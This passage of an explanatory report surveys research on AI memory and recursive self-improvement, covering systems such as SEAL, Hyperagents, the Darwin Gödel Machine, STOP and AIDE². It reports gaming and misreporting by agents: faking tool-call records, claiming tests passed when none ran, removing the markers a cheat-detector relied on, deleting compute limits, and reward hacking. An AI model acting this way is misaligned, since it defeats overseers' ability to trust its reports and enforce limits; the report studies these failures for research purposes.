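For example, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

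The simplest system kept the whole history in the model's input. Others had a dedicated part for memory. The notepad system let the model keep its own notes, Mem0 automatically picked out facts and retrieved the most relevant ones, and ACE maintained a "playbook" that it updated after each problem. Claude Code kept one long conversation and summarised it when it grew too long. The table shows their results with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both from early 2026.

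| Model | System | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the input | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the input | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

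None of the dedicated memory systems clearly beat plain in-context learning, and most did worse. The small differences in the table, such as the one between Mem0 and the whole history, are well within the margin of error. These results are fairly direct evidence that an AI doesn't need a separate memory system to learn from a series of tasks.

The best system still missed about three quarters of the possible gain. Agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it after feedback showed it was wrong. On one task, which involved using several studies to work out how diseases spread, hardly any system learned anything. Newer models may do better, but these failures look more like poor judgement about evidence than a lack of storage for it.

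The benchmark can't settle Patel's argument, though. Each series has only tens of problems, so keeping everything in the input is still practical, but it might not be after six months. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes a model's weights.

### Notes and frequent retraining

Written memory can last for months and costs little to store, but Patel doubts that it can teach an AI new skills. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner. No matter how many students follow, none will learn to play well from the notes.

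The saxophone analogy works for skills that are hard to put into words, but much of what an AI needs for research can be written down. If an agent spends a day working out how to run an experiment without crashing the company's computers, it can save a working program for the next agent to run immediately. An agent that edits its own harness keeps lessons this way. Notes seem much less useful for good taste in choosing experiments, which even experienced scientists find hard to explain.

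Dan Biderman, whose company Engram works on AI memory, thinks that AI needs both notes and intuition, and that current systems depend too much on notes. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he says that people should never give up taking notes, but that they also come back to work the next day with "some new intuition" about where to look.

Frequent retraining would put the lessons into the weights without adding a part to the AI, because developers already have a training process. Behrouz and colleagues accept that retraining on a larger dataset works, but say it costs too much to do often. Smaller, more frequent updates are cheaper but tend to cause catastrophic forgetting.

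Some products do retrain on their users' behavior. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which help train it for the same task. Patel points out that this wouldn't work for lessons that matter to only one user, such as the shop's rule about refunds, because training needs far more examples than one shop can provide.

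This is less of a problem for recursive self-improvement than for most jobs. An AI company might have thousands of agents working on the same code and similar experiments, so their lessons would often overlap. The company also already trains new models, and it can include records of successful research in the next one's training. Each model could stay frozen after training while the series of models kept improving. Improvement would be slower than if every model learned as it worked, since lessons would have to wait for the next training run.

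### Machinery for changing the weights

Other researchers have built machinery specifically for getting lessons into the weights. A 2025 system called SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models) lets a model write its own study material. It works in rounds:

1. The model reads something new, such as a passage of text, and writes several sets of notes about it for use as training data.
2. For each set, a training program makes a copy of the model and trains it on the notes.
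3. The copies take a test on the new material.
4. The program rewards the model for notes that led to better results, so that it learns to write more useful ones.

The training program is outside the model and doesn't change. But the model selects what it is trained on, and its selections improve.

Another 2025 project, Nested Learning, changes the design of the network. Ali Behrouz and his colleagues at Google think of an ordinary transformer as having memories at two extreme speeds. Attention constantly takes in new information but loses it when the input ends, while the weights in the other layers never change after training. Their Hope network adds blocks of weights that update at speeds in between, so one block might update ten times for every update to the next. Knowledge can then pass gradually from fast blocks to slower, more stable ones. This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent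 it, because the network's capacity is fixed.

Behrouz and colleagues tried to solve this in 2026 by giving the model periods of "sleep", when it takes in little or no new information. Sleep has two stages. In the first, the model moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one:

1. The system works out the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
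3. It trains only the new weights, until the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
4. It applies the update and clears the small sets of weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, which makes room for new learning.

The old weights in the slower block stay fixed during this training, so the new knowledge is less likely to damage them. Patel describes a related method called self-distillation, which trains a model to respond as it would if its input contained a whole session's experience.

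The second stage, "dreaming", builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, and randomly mixes in some unrelated knowledge so that it might find new connections. The system picks the most promising of these dreams, tries each one on a copy of the model, and rewards the model for dreams that help.

The researchers tested this by giving models either one passage or 200 passages to learn at once, then asking questions without showing the passages again.

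| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training, no dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the model write its own study material, and the full sleep method adds a little more. The questions tested recall without access to the passages, which a frozen model can't do. A model that could still see the passages, or had saved them in a file, could have looked up the answers.

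Moving knowledge into slower blocks helped more when a model had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of what it had gained. A version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

In another test, models had to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. In-context learning solved none of the puzzles, SEAL solved 72.5% and sleep solved 80%. But the test used only eight puzzles and a very small model, with about a billion weights. Larger frozen models can solve many such puzzles from the examples alone, so the result is weak evidence on whether the best models need methods like SEAL or sleep.

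SEAL and sleep are literally dedicated subsystems for learning, because engineers designed them for that purpose. They show that such subsystems can make learning last, at least in small models, but they haven't replaced the ordinary approach. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the sleep method in October 2026, still described modern language models as largely static once in use.

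Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming a process of recursive self-improvement. The description partly fits, because the model is trained to write its own lessons, and better lessons could help it write better ones still. But people chose the reward and the sleep schedule, and the model can't change either. The experiments also don't show whether a model that has slept many times learns more from its next sleep than it did from its first.

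## What happens in experiments when the improving part is fixed, merged or editable?

SEAL and the sleep method keep most of the improvement procedure fixed. Some agents can rewrite much more of it. Most of these agents run on a frozen model and improve only the harness, which takes much less compute than training. They differ in where the improver is and whether it can change, so comparing them is the most direct way to find out what a separate improver adds.

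### A separate improver that never changes

The simplest arrangement is ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024. Its improver, called a meta agent, writes a new task agent, tests it, and stores it with its score in an archive that the meta agent consults before writing the next one. The meta agent never edits itself, so Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison don't count ADAS as self-improving in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). They also point out that the meta agent changes only one function in the task agent's code.

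A fixed improver can still achieve a lot. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for agents that all use GPT-3.5 on a set of maths problems in several languages. An agent that simply reasons step by step scores 28.0%, the best of seven agents designed by people scores 39.0%, and the agent designed by ADAS, whose improver is fixed, scores 53.4%.

### One agent in both roles

Robeyns and colleagues built SICA, a coding agent that also edits its own code. Each round has three steps:

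1. SICA runs the newest version of the agent on a set of benchmarks and records its score, cost and speed.
2. It picks the best version so far, using a formula that gives half the weight to the score and a quarter each to cost and speed.
3. That version looks through the records, chooses an improvement and makes it, which produces the next version.

The main test was 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require an agent to fix real bugs in open-source software. SICA solved 17% of them at first and 53% after 14 rounds. It could initially change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote itself tools that edit just the relevant lines. Later it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

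Progress was uneven. The score was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With only 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The overall rise is too large to be due to chance, but 53% is the best of 16 noisy scores, so it is probably a little higher than the true score.

SICA improved much less on difficult maths and science questions, where a better harness can't add much because the model already answers most of them correctly without it. One of SICA's models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the whole agent started with an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA added to itself interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

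These scores also don't show whether SICA got better at improving itself. Testing this would require a second run in which the original agent made every change. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the whole field of self-improvement, that a series of better agents doesn't establish that the improver has got better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced in 2025, also uses one coding agent in both roles. It replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. It keeps its earlier versions in an archive and chooses partly at random which ones to build on, so a version that looks mediocre can still lead to a good one. Its developers reported that its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages.

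*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in this process that the agent could not edit. Before each change, a model receives a hand-written prompt containing the agent's code, the record of a task the agent attempted and the test results, with an instruction to propose one general improvement. The model has to write its plan as a GitHub issue, the format in which programmers report bugs and request features. The agent then works on this issue as it would on any other, but in its own code. This makes improving itself as similar as possible to the work on which it is scored.

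### Improvers that edit themselves

A designer can also start with an improver and have it work on its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then gave this program its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

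On the right, the first $I_{t-1}$ is the improver being run, and the second is its own code, which it is trying to improve. $L$ is the language model, which stays the same. The score $\hat{u}$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on some ordinary tasks.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. Each string has a label that depends on whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels. Average scores rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the model, and the improver acquired search methods such as genetic algorithms. The same procedure lowered the scores with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three models had the same dedicated improver, so it was useful only to a model that was good enough at programming.

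Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 wrote and tested it on five tasks that were not used to develop it.

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String distance puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Logic problem (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
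| The original puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better on all five tasks, though only slightly on the second. This is better evidence of recursion than SICA's rising score, because it compares two improvers on the same starting solutions. Zelikman and colleagues still don't call it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

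Gödel Agent merges the improver and the task agent into one running program. The program can read its own code in memory, test itself, rewrite any of that code while it runs, and start another round. Yin and colleagues compared it with ADAS, using GPT-3.5 for both.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step reasoning | ADAS (fixed improver) | Gödel Agent (edits its improver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
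| Maths in several languages | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent is clearly ahead only in maths. When the researchers removed the restrictions, its maths score rose to 90.6%, mainly because it started asking more powerful models such as GPT-4o for help. This help improved its answers but didn't make it better at improving itself.

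A program that can edit its own improver can break it. In 100 trials on the maths problems, performance fell temporarily in 92 and ended below its starting level in 14. Another four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. An agent can't break a separate improver in this way. The archives in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine also limit the damage, since a broken version doesn't erase the working ones.

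### Separate improvers that learn

A separate improver can also change over time. *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs its task agent on a small model with 4 or 8 billion weights, and a separate meta agent on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The meta agent reads the task agent's failures and chooses whether to train the small model, rewrite its harness or guide it to revise its answers. It records what worked in a library of skills and principles, which it uses in later rounds. The meta agent's weights never change, so it learns only through its own harness.

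Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the smaller task agent on programming, tool use and questions that require searching. Its average score began at 37.5. After five rounds it reached 45.5 when the meta agent could not learn, and 51.2 when it could. The fixed improver therefore produced

$$\frac{45.5 - 37.5}{51.2 - 37.5} \approx 58\%$$

of the total gain.

They also gave successive versions of the meta agent the same original task agent to improve. Zhou, Yang and colleagues proposed a similar test of whether a system has become better at improving. The first version raised the average to 41.1, the second to 40.8, and the next three to 47.8, 49.8 and 51.3.

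The result is encouraging, but the later versions had already spent several rounds working on that task agent and its descendants. Their libraries might have contained fixes for its particular weaknesses, so they may have become better at improving that agent without necessarily being better at improving others.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a frozen model controls a simulated robot arm and an improver rewrites the rules and facts that the model reads. The system can also rewrite the written instructions that the improver follows. On the first attempt, it filled those instructions with advice about operating this particular arm. Yang and Xu then added a check that rejected anything specific to the robot, and one rewrite passed.

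Agents produced under the rewritten instructions scored higher on new tasks, but the difference could be due to chance because each version had only three runs. The gains from the human-written instructions were much clearer. In five runs, the resulting agents completed 18 to 42 more of 99 new attempts than the starting agent.

The skill of the model inside the improver also matters a lot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried three models as the meta agent on a programming test, each with the same kind of dedicated improver. The task agent gained 24.4 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.9 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, a strong model that improves a much weaker one isn't improving itself, and RSIFlow doesn't test whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same for a model as good as itself.

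MetaRSI avoids this problem by using one model for every job. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three "operators", which write training data, edit the harness and train the weights. A scheduler sets the order in which they run and can rewrite how each one generates proposals. A meta agent later revises how the scheduler chooses. This looks like the hierarchy in the regress argument, with each level improving the one below.

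But the same model can fill the roles at all these levels, because Tan and colleagues define each role by what it may read and write. A person can also take over any role. Here a "dedicated subsystem" is a set of instructions and permissions for a general-purpose model. It would be hard to find by inspecting the model, because the specialised part is in the software around it.

### An improver inside the program it edits

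Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make the most careful comparison of fixed and editable improvers. Their "hyperagent" is a single program with two parts: a task agent, and a meta agent that can edit the whole program, including itself. Both start out simple. The task agent calls a frozen model once to get an answer. The meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its main instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase".

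In each round, the system picks one or more programs from an archive, has each one write a changed version of itself, tests the new versions and adds the working ones to the archive. The chance of picking a program depends on this weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the program's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the three best programs, and $n$ is the number of working offspring the program has. A program that scores 0.1 above the average and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.18. One that scores 0.1 below the average but has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker program next. This weighting stops the search from concentrating on a few early successes.

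The main experiment covered two tasks at once. In the first, the task agent reads a paper and predicts whether a leading AI conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing during training. The robot had to learn to walk forward during development, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

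Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives the median final test score, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
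| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

In the version with a frozen improver, the original meta agent makes every change, as in ADAS. The full system did significantly better in both areas, and it also needed the archive. Some of its best reviewing agents beat a human-designed one, which scored 0.630.

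The zeros make the difference look bigger than it is. Random guesses about whether a conference accepted each paper would be right about half the time, but the starting agent scored 0.0 because the scoring program couldn't read answers that weren't in the required format. A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs with a frozen improver ended with no correct answers, presumably because they never fixed the formatting. The researchers also gave new agents a short first test in both areas, and an agent that failed either one got no credit for the remaining training tasks. A version that had fixed its paper reviews but couldn't write a usable reward function would therefore have scored close to zero.

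The comparison with the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine avoids most of these difficulties. For that version, people rewrote the fixed instruction step to suit reviewing and robotics. Hyperagents had higher medians in both areas, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, Hyperagents produced jumping robots in almost every run, while the customised version often got no further than robots that stood tall.

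The experiment is good evidence that a crude improver needs to be editable, but it doesn't show that an editable improver beats a well-designed one with a fixed part. The main advantage of the editable improver may be that people don't have to redesign that part for every new kind of task.

### Moving the improver to a new job

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the improver separately. They took programs that had developed on paper review and robotics and froze each one's improver so that it could not get better during the test. Each improver then had 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new task, grading solutions to very difficult maths problems. They measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one the improver produced.

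The original meta agent and improvers from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median gain of 0.0, while improvers from the hyperagents had a median gain of 0.630.

The benefit could have come from either part of the transferred program, so the researchers also moved each part on its own.

| What they transferred | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
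| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. During the earlier runs, it had written a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory for storing its conclusions. In one note, it recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers. In another, it recorded that version 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94% of them. Tools like these are useful for improving almost any agent, which probably explains why they transferred.

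The original maths grader also started at 0.0 because of the format problem, so an improver that has already solved this problem for paper review has a large advantage. These scores don't separate that advantage from better judgement about what to change. A grader with its format already fixed would be a fairer starting point.

The head start from the transferred improver also mattered less over time. When the improvers could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred programs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The transferred improver sped up early progress, but there is no clear sign that it raised the highest score the programs could reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

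Still, this is the strongest evidence so far for a distinct improving function. Although both parts belonged to the same editable program, the researchers could take one out and show that it was responsible for most of the later improvement. That part, the meta agent, was also literally a dedicated subsystem, because people designed it to modify agents. But they designed very little of it. It began with a one-line instruction and two general tools, and a general-purpose model wrote the useful additions. If self-improvement needs no more dedicated machinery than this, anyone with a capable coding model could supply it in minutes.

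### Why coding hides the difference

The programming results alone give little evidence that a separate improver is needed. On the full Polyglot test, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has a fixed instruction step, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider the two improvements comparable.

In programming, an agent that gets better at finding and fixing bugs also gets better at finding and fixing faults in its own code. A high score on ordinary programming tasks is therefore some evidence that the agent will be a good improver, so the system can use these scores to choose its improvers.

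This stops working when the task isn't coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes poetry, which could become an excellent poet without getting better at changing its own code. Selecting agents for their poetry alone wouldn't particularly favor good improvers, so someone would have to design the improving part well or let it develop separately.

A test of bug fixing covers many of the skills that AI research requires, but it might miss others, such as choosing experiments. The more of the job a test covers, the less an AI should need a separate improver.

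### What every system kept fixed

All of these systems except ADAS let some part of the improver change, but none makes the whole improvement process editable. People chose the tests in every case, and the improver's model was frozen in all but MetaRSI.

| System | Improver | What can change in the improver | What else stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Separate agent | Nothing | The improver's whole harness |
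| SICA | Best agent so far | All of its code | Formula for choosing the best agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent itself | Most of its code | Instruction step and selection rule |
| STOP | Separate program | All of its code | Scoring rule and number of rounds |
| Gödel Agent | The running program | All of its code | The overall goal |
| RSIFlow | Separate agent | Its harness | Rule for accepting changes |
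| Yang and Xu's robot agent | Separate model | Its instructions | Safety condition and rule for accepting changes |
| MetaRSI | One model in several roles | Its weights, and how it proposes and schedules changes | Final evaluation, release rule and budget |
| Hyperagents | Part of one program | All of its code | Selection rule and number of rounds |

Researchers keep the tests fixed so that they can compare one version with another, and because an agent that could change its tests could raise its score without getting any better. Zelikman and colleagues first put limits on computing time and model use in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring rule, which the improver couldn't edit.

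Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have begun to let hyperagents change the selection rule as well, with promising early results. They also accept that every real system will have some fixed boundary, even if that is only its hardware. The most important limit for now is probably the frozen model, because the same model has to write and use all the tools and notes an agent adds.

### A model that edits its own weights

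In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tried to remove this limit without using a training program. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to a copy of its own weights and asked it to make itself better at maths. They call this "self-rewriting". A session works like this:

1. The model sees how it did on some practice problems and how its answers failed.
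2. It writes code to inspect or change the weights in the copy.
3. It can ask for up to 20 test runs, which compare the original with the edited copy on the same problems or show the numbers inside the network as it reads a text.
4. It submits the edit, or withdraws it if the tests don't support it.

The software blocks any attempt to use gradient descent, so the model has to work out every change itself.

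In one session, the model saw that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before they were finished, but that 96% of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that it reasoned well but didn't know when to stop. It then compared the numbers inside the network for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't, and found the average difference between them, a direction $u$. At first it tried to remove this direction near the end of the network, which made things worse. It then tried a much earlier layer, layer 8, and made this change to two grids of weights:

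$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This reduces the layer's output in that direction by 5%. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

Later sessions added a safeguard in which the software tested each edit once, before submission, on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of those edits scored significantly higher than the original model, by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The original model sometimes ran out of space while answering, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of space.

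The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers replaced eight rows of one grid of weights with large random numbers, which reduced accuracy from 58.5% to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted. It measured the grids, found one with a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other grids. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the grid it had identified, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 grids had lowered accuracy.

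These results weaken the objection that a model could never make sense of its own weights. The model ran experiments on itself and looked for patterns, as an engineer might with an unfamiliar machine, so it didn't need to understand billions of unlabelled numbers one by one. But fixing a tendency to ramble, or finding a few enormous numbers, is much easier than redesigning how a network reasons, and these results don't suggest that the model could do that yet.

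The experiments also suggest that general skill matters more than a dedicated subsystem. Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to three smaller models from the same family. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits to itself. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights, and the edited versions could no longer solve the problems. As far as anyone knows, the largest model had no dedicated machinery for editing weights that the others lacked, but it was better at programming and at responding to test results. However, the evidence comes from only one family of models, with very few sessions for each of the smaller ones.

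Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones. Three unrelated edits would appear in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance. More importantly, the original model did all the editing. To test for recursion, the researchers would need to have the model from session 8 run session 9 and see whether it found better edits than the original could.

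## Does a self-improving system need a separate judge of its changes?

A system that edits itself needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Otherwise, it would keep harmful changes as readily as helpful ones, and its ability would drift.

The rarer good changes are, the more accurate the judge has to be. Suppose a share $g$ of proposed changes would raise an agent's ability by one point, and the rest would lower it by one point. The judge assesses each change correctly with probability $p$, and the agent keeps whatever the judge approves. The average gain per proposal is

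$$gp - (1-g)(1-p) = p + g - 1$$

If half the proposals are good, any judge that is right more than half the time will produce progress on average. If only 10% are good, the judge has to be right more than 90% of the time, or the agent will get worse. Real changes vary in size, and large effects are easier to detect, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

### An agent that can edit its own judge

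Suppose an agent fixes 50 of 100 bugs and can edit both its own code and the program that scores it. It is considering two changes.

| Change | Bugs fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Add a better search tool | 55 | 55 |
| Make the scorer count every attempt as a fix | 50 | 100 |

If the agent keeps the change with the highest score, it will edit the scorer and get no better at fixing bugs. Every later version will also score 100, so the score can no longer guide improvement. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because selecting for high scores will favour the edit however it came about. EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic succeeded in much the same way.

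The result depends on which version of the judge evaluates the edit. Under the old scorer, the agent with the edited scorer would still get 50 and lose to the one with the search tool. Similarly, the Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful by its current definition of success. So a judge can change over time, as long as a proposed judge doesn't approve itself.

Even an unedited judge can fail if the agent controls the evidence. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool. In one case it reported that a set of tests had all passed when it hadn't run any. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set the system to remove this fault from its own agents.

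The check for fake tool calls relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could score one point for avoiding fake calls and another for actually using tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average of 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes without solving the problem. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect a fake. The edit looked like ordinary tidying because it replaced the markers with a neater record format.

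The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it edited itself. The agent cheated more often when the code was visible, so hiding it helped, but the researchers also needed to protect the log.

### A scorer the agent may not touch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which a coding agent experiments with ways to train a language model. It has three main files. The agent may edit `train.py`, which contains the model and its training program (techntrek, 2026). It may not edit `prepare.py`, which prepares the data, or change the evaluation. A person writes `program.md`, which tells the agent how to do its research.

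Each experiment trains a model for five minutes and then measures how well it predicts text that it didn't train on. The score is in bits per byte, roughly how much information is still missing to identify each byte of the text after the model's prediction, so lower is better. The score doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens, so the agent can't improve it just by changing the model's vocabulary.

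*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, shows 83 experiments from which the agent kept 15 changes. One of them halved the amount of text in each training step, so more steps fit into the five minutes.

Separating the judge from the improver this way takes very little effort, but it has weaknesses. The ban on editing the scorer is only an instruction, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent ignored a similar one. In this setup, the agent also sees results from the same test text after every experiment, so it may keep a few changes that suit that text by chance. Some changes that help in a five-minute run might not help in a longer one.

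Autoresearch isn't recursive by itself, because the small model it trains doesn't replace the agent that runs the experiments.

### AIDE² and hidden tests

AIDE², which the company Weco AI announced in July 2026, applies this kind of search to research agents themselves. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. An improver reads the code and results of earlier agents and rewrites the best one so far.
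2. The new agent works on a set of AI research tasks, with the same budget as every other version. It can see a public score for each solution it tries.
3. It submits one solution for each task, and the system scores these on hidden data.
4. If the average hidden score is the best so far, the new agent becomes the one that the improver edits next.

The tasks involved training models, solving programming puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. The improver was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. It stayed fixed while it rewrote agents that shared its general design but ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

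The main run lasted eight days without human help. The improver proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent. If only about 7% of the proposals were good, the formula above implies that a judge would have to be right more than 93% of the time.

The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. The final agent also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks below.

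Since the system chose agents by their hidden scores, some of the rise could have been luck. Zhou, Yang and colleagues argue more generally that showing a system has improved takes an independent evaluation, not just a pass on its internal check. For this, Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
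|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the initial agent on the first three, but its lead over Weco's agent was clear only in the programming contests. The weather result is striking because nothing in the run involved weather. However, it comes from one task with three attempts per agent, and the two weaker agents' results varied a lot.

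The hidden scores also revealed some false gains. Over three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that selected by that score would have accepted them. These gains didn't necessarily come from cheating, since a solution can also fit the visible data too closely or score well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues didn't run a version that selected on public scores, so the total benefit of hiding the tests is unknown.

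They did test for reward hacking, in which an agent raises a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. A result counted as hacking if the program looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of the speedup in a real training run. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for Weco's agent. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 38 cases, but the selection process doesn't seem to have encouraged reward hacking.

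Even in AIDE², the agent could affect the judge to some extent. One task's hidden scoring program failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The fix was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its scorer might also be able to weaken it.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the run had produced a better improver. They put an agent from the middle of the run in the improver's role and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, so the test was inconclusive. AIDE² is good evidence that an AI guided by a reliable judge can produce better research agents, but much weaker evidence that those agents are better at improving AI.

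### Models that mark their own work

A model can also act as its own judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a model that writes several answers to a request and scores them. A training program then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging answers. The researchers left open whether it would eventually learn to exploit its own scoring.

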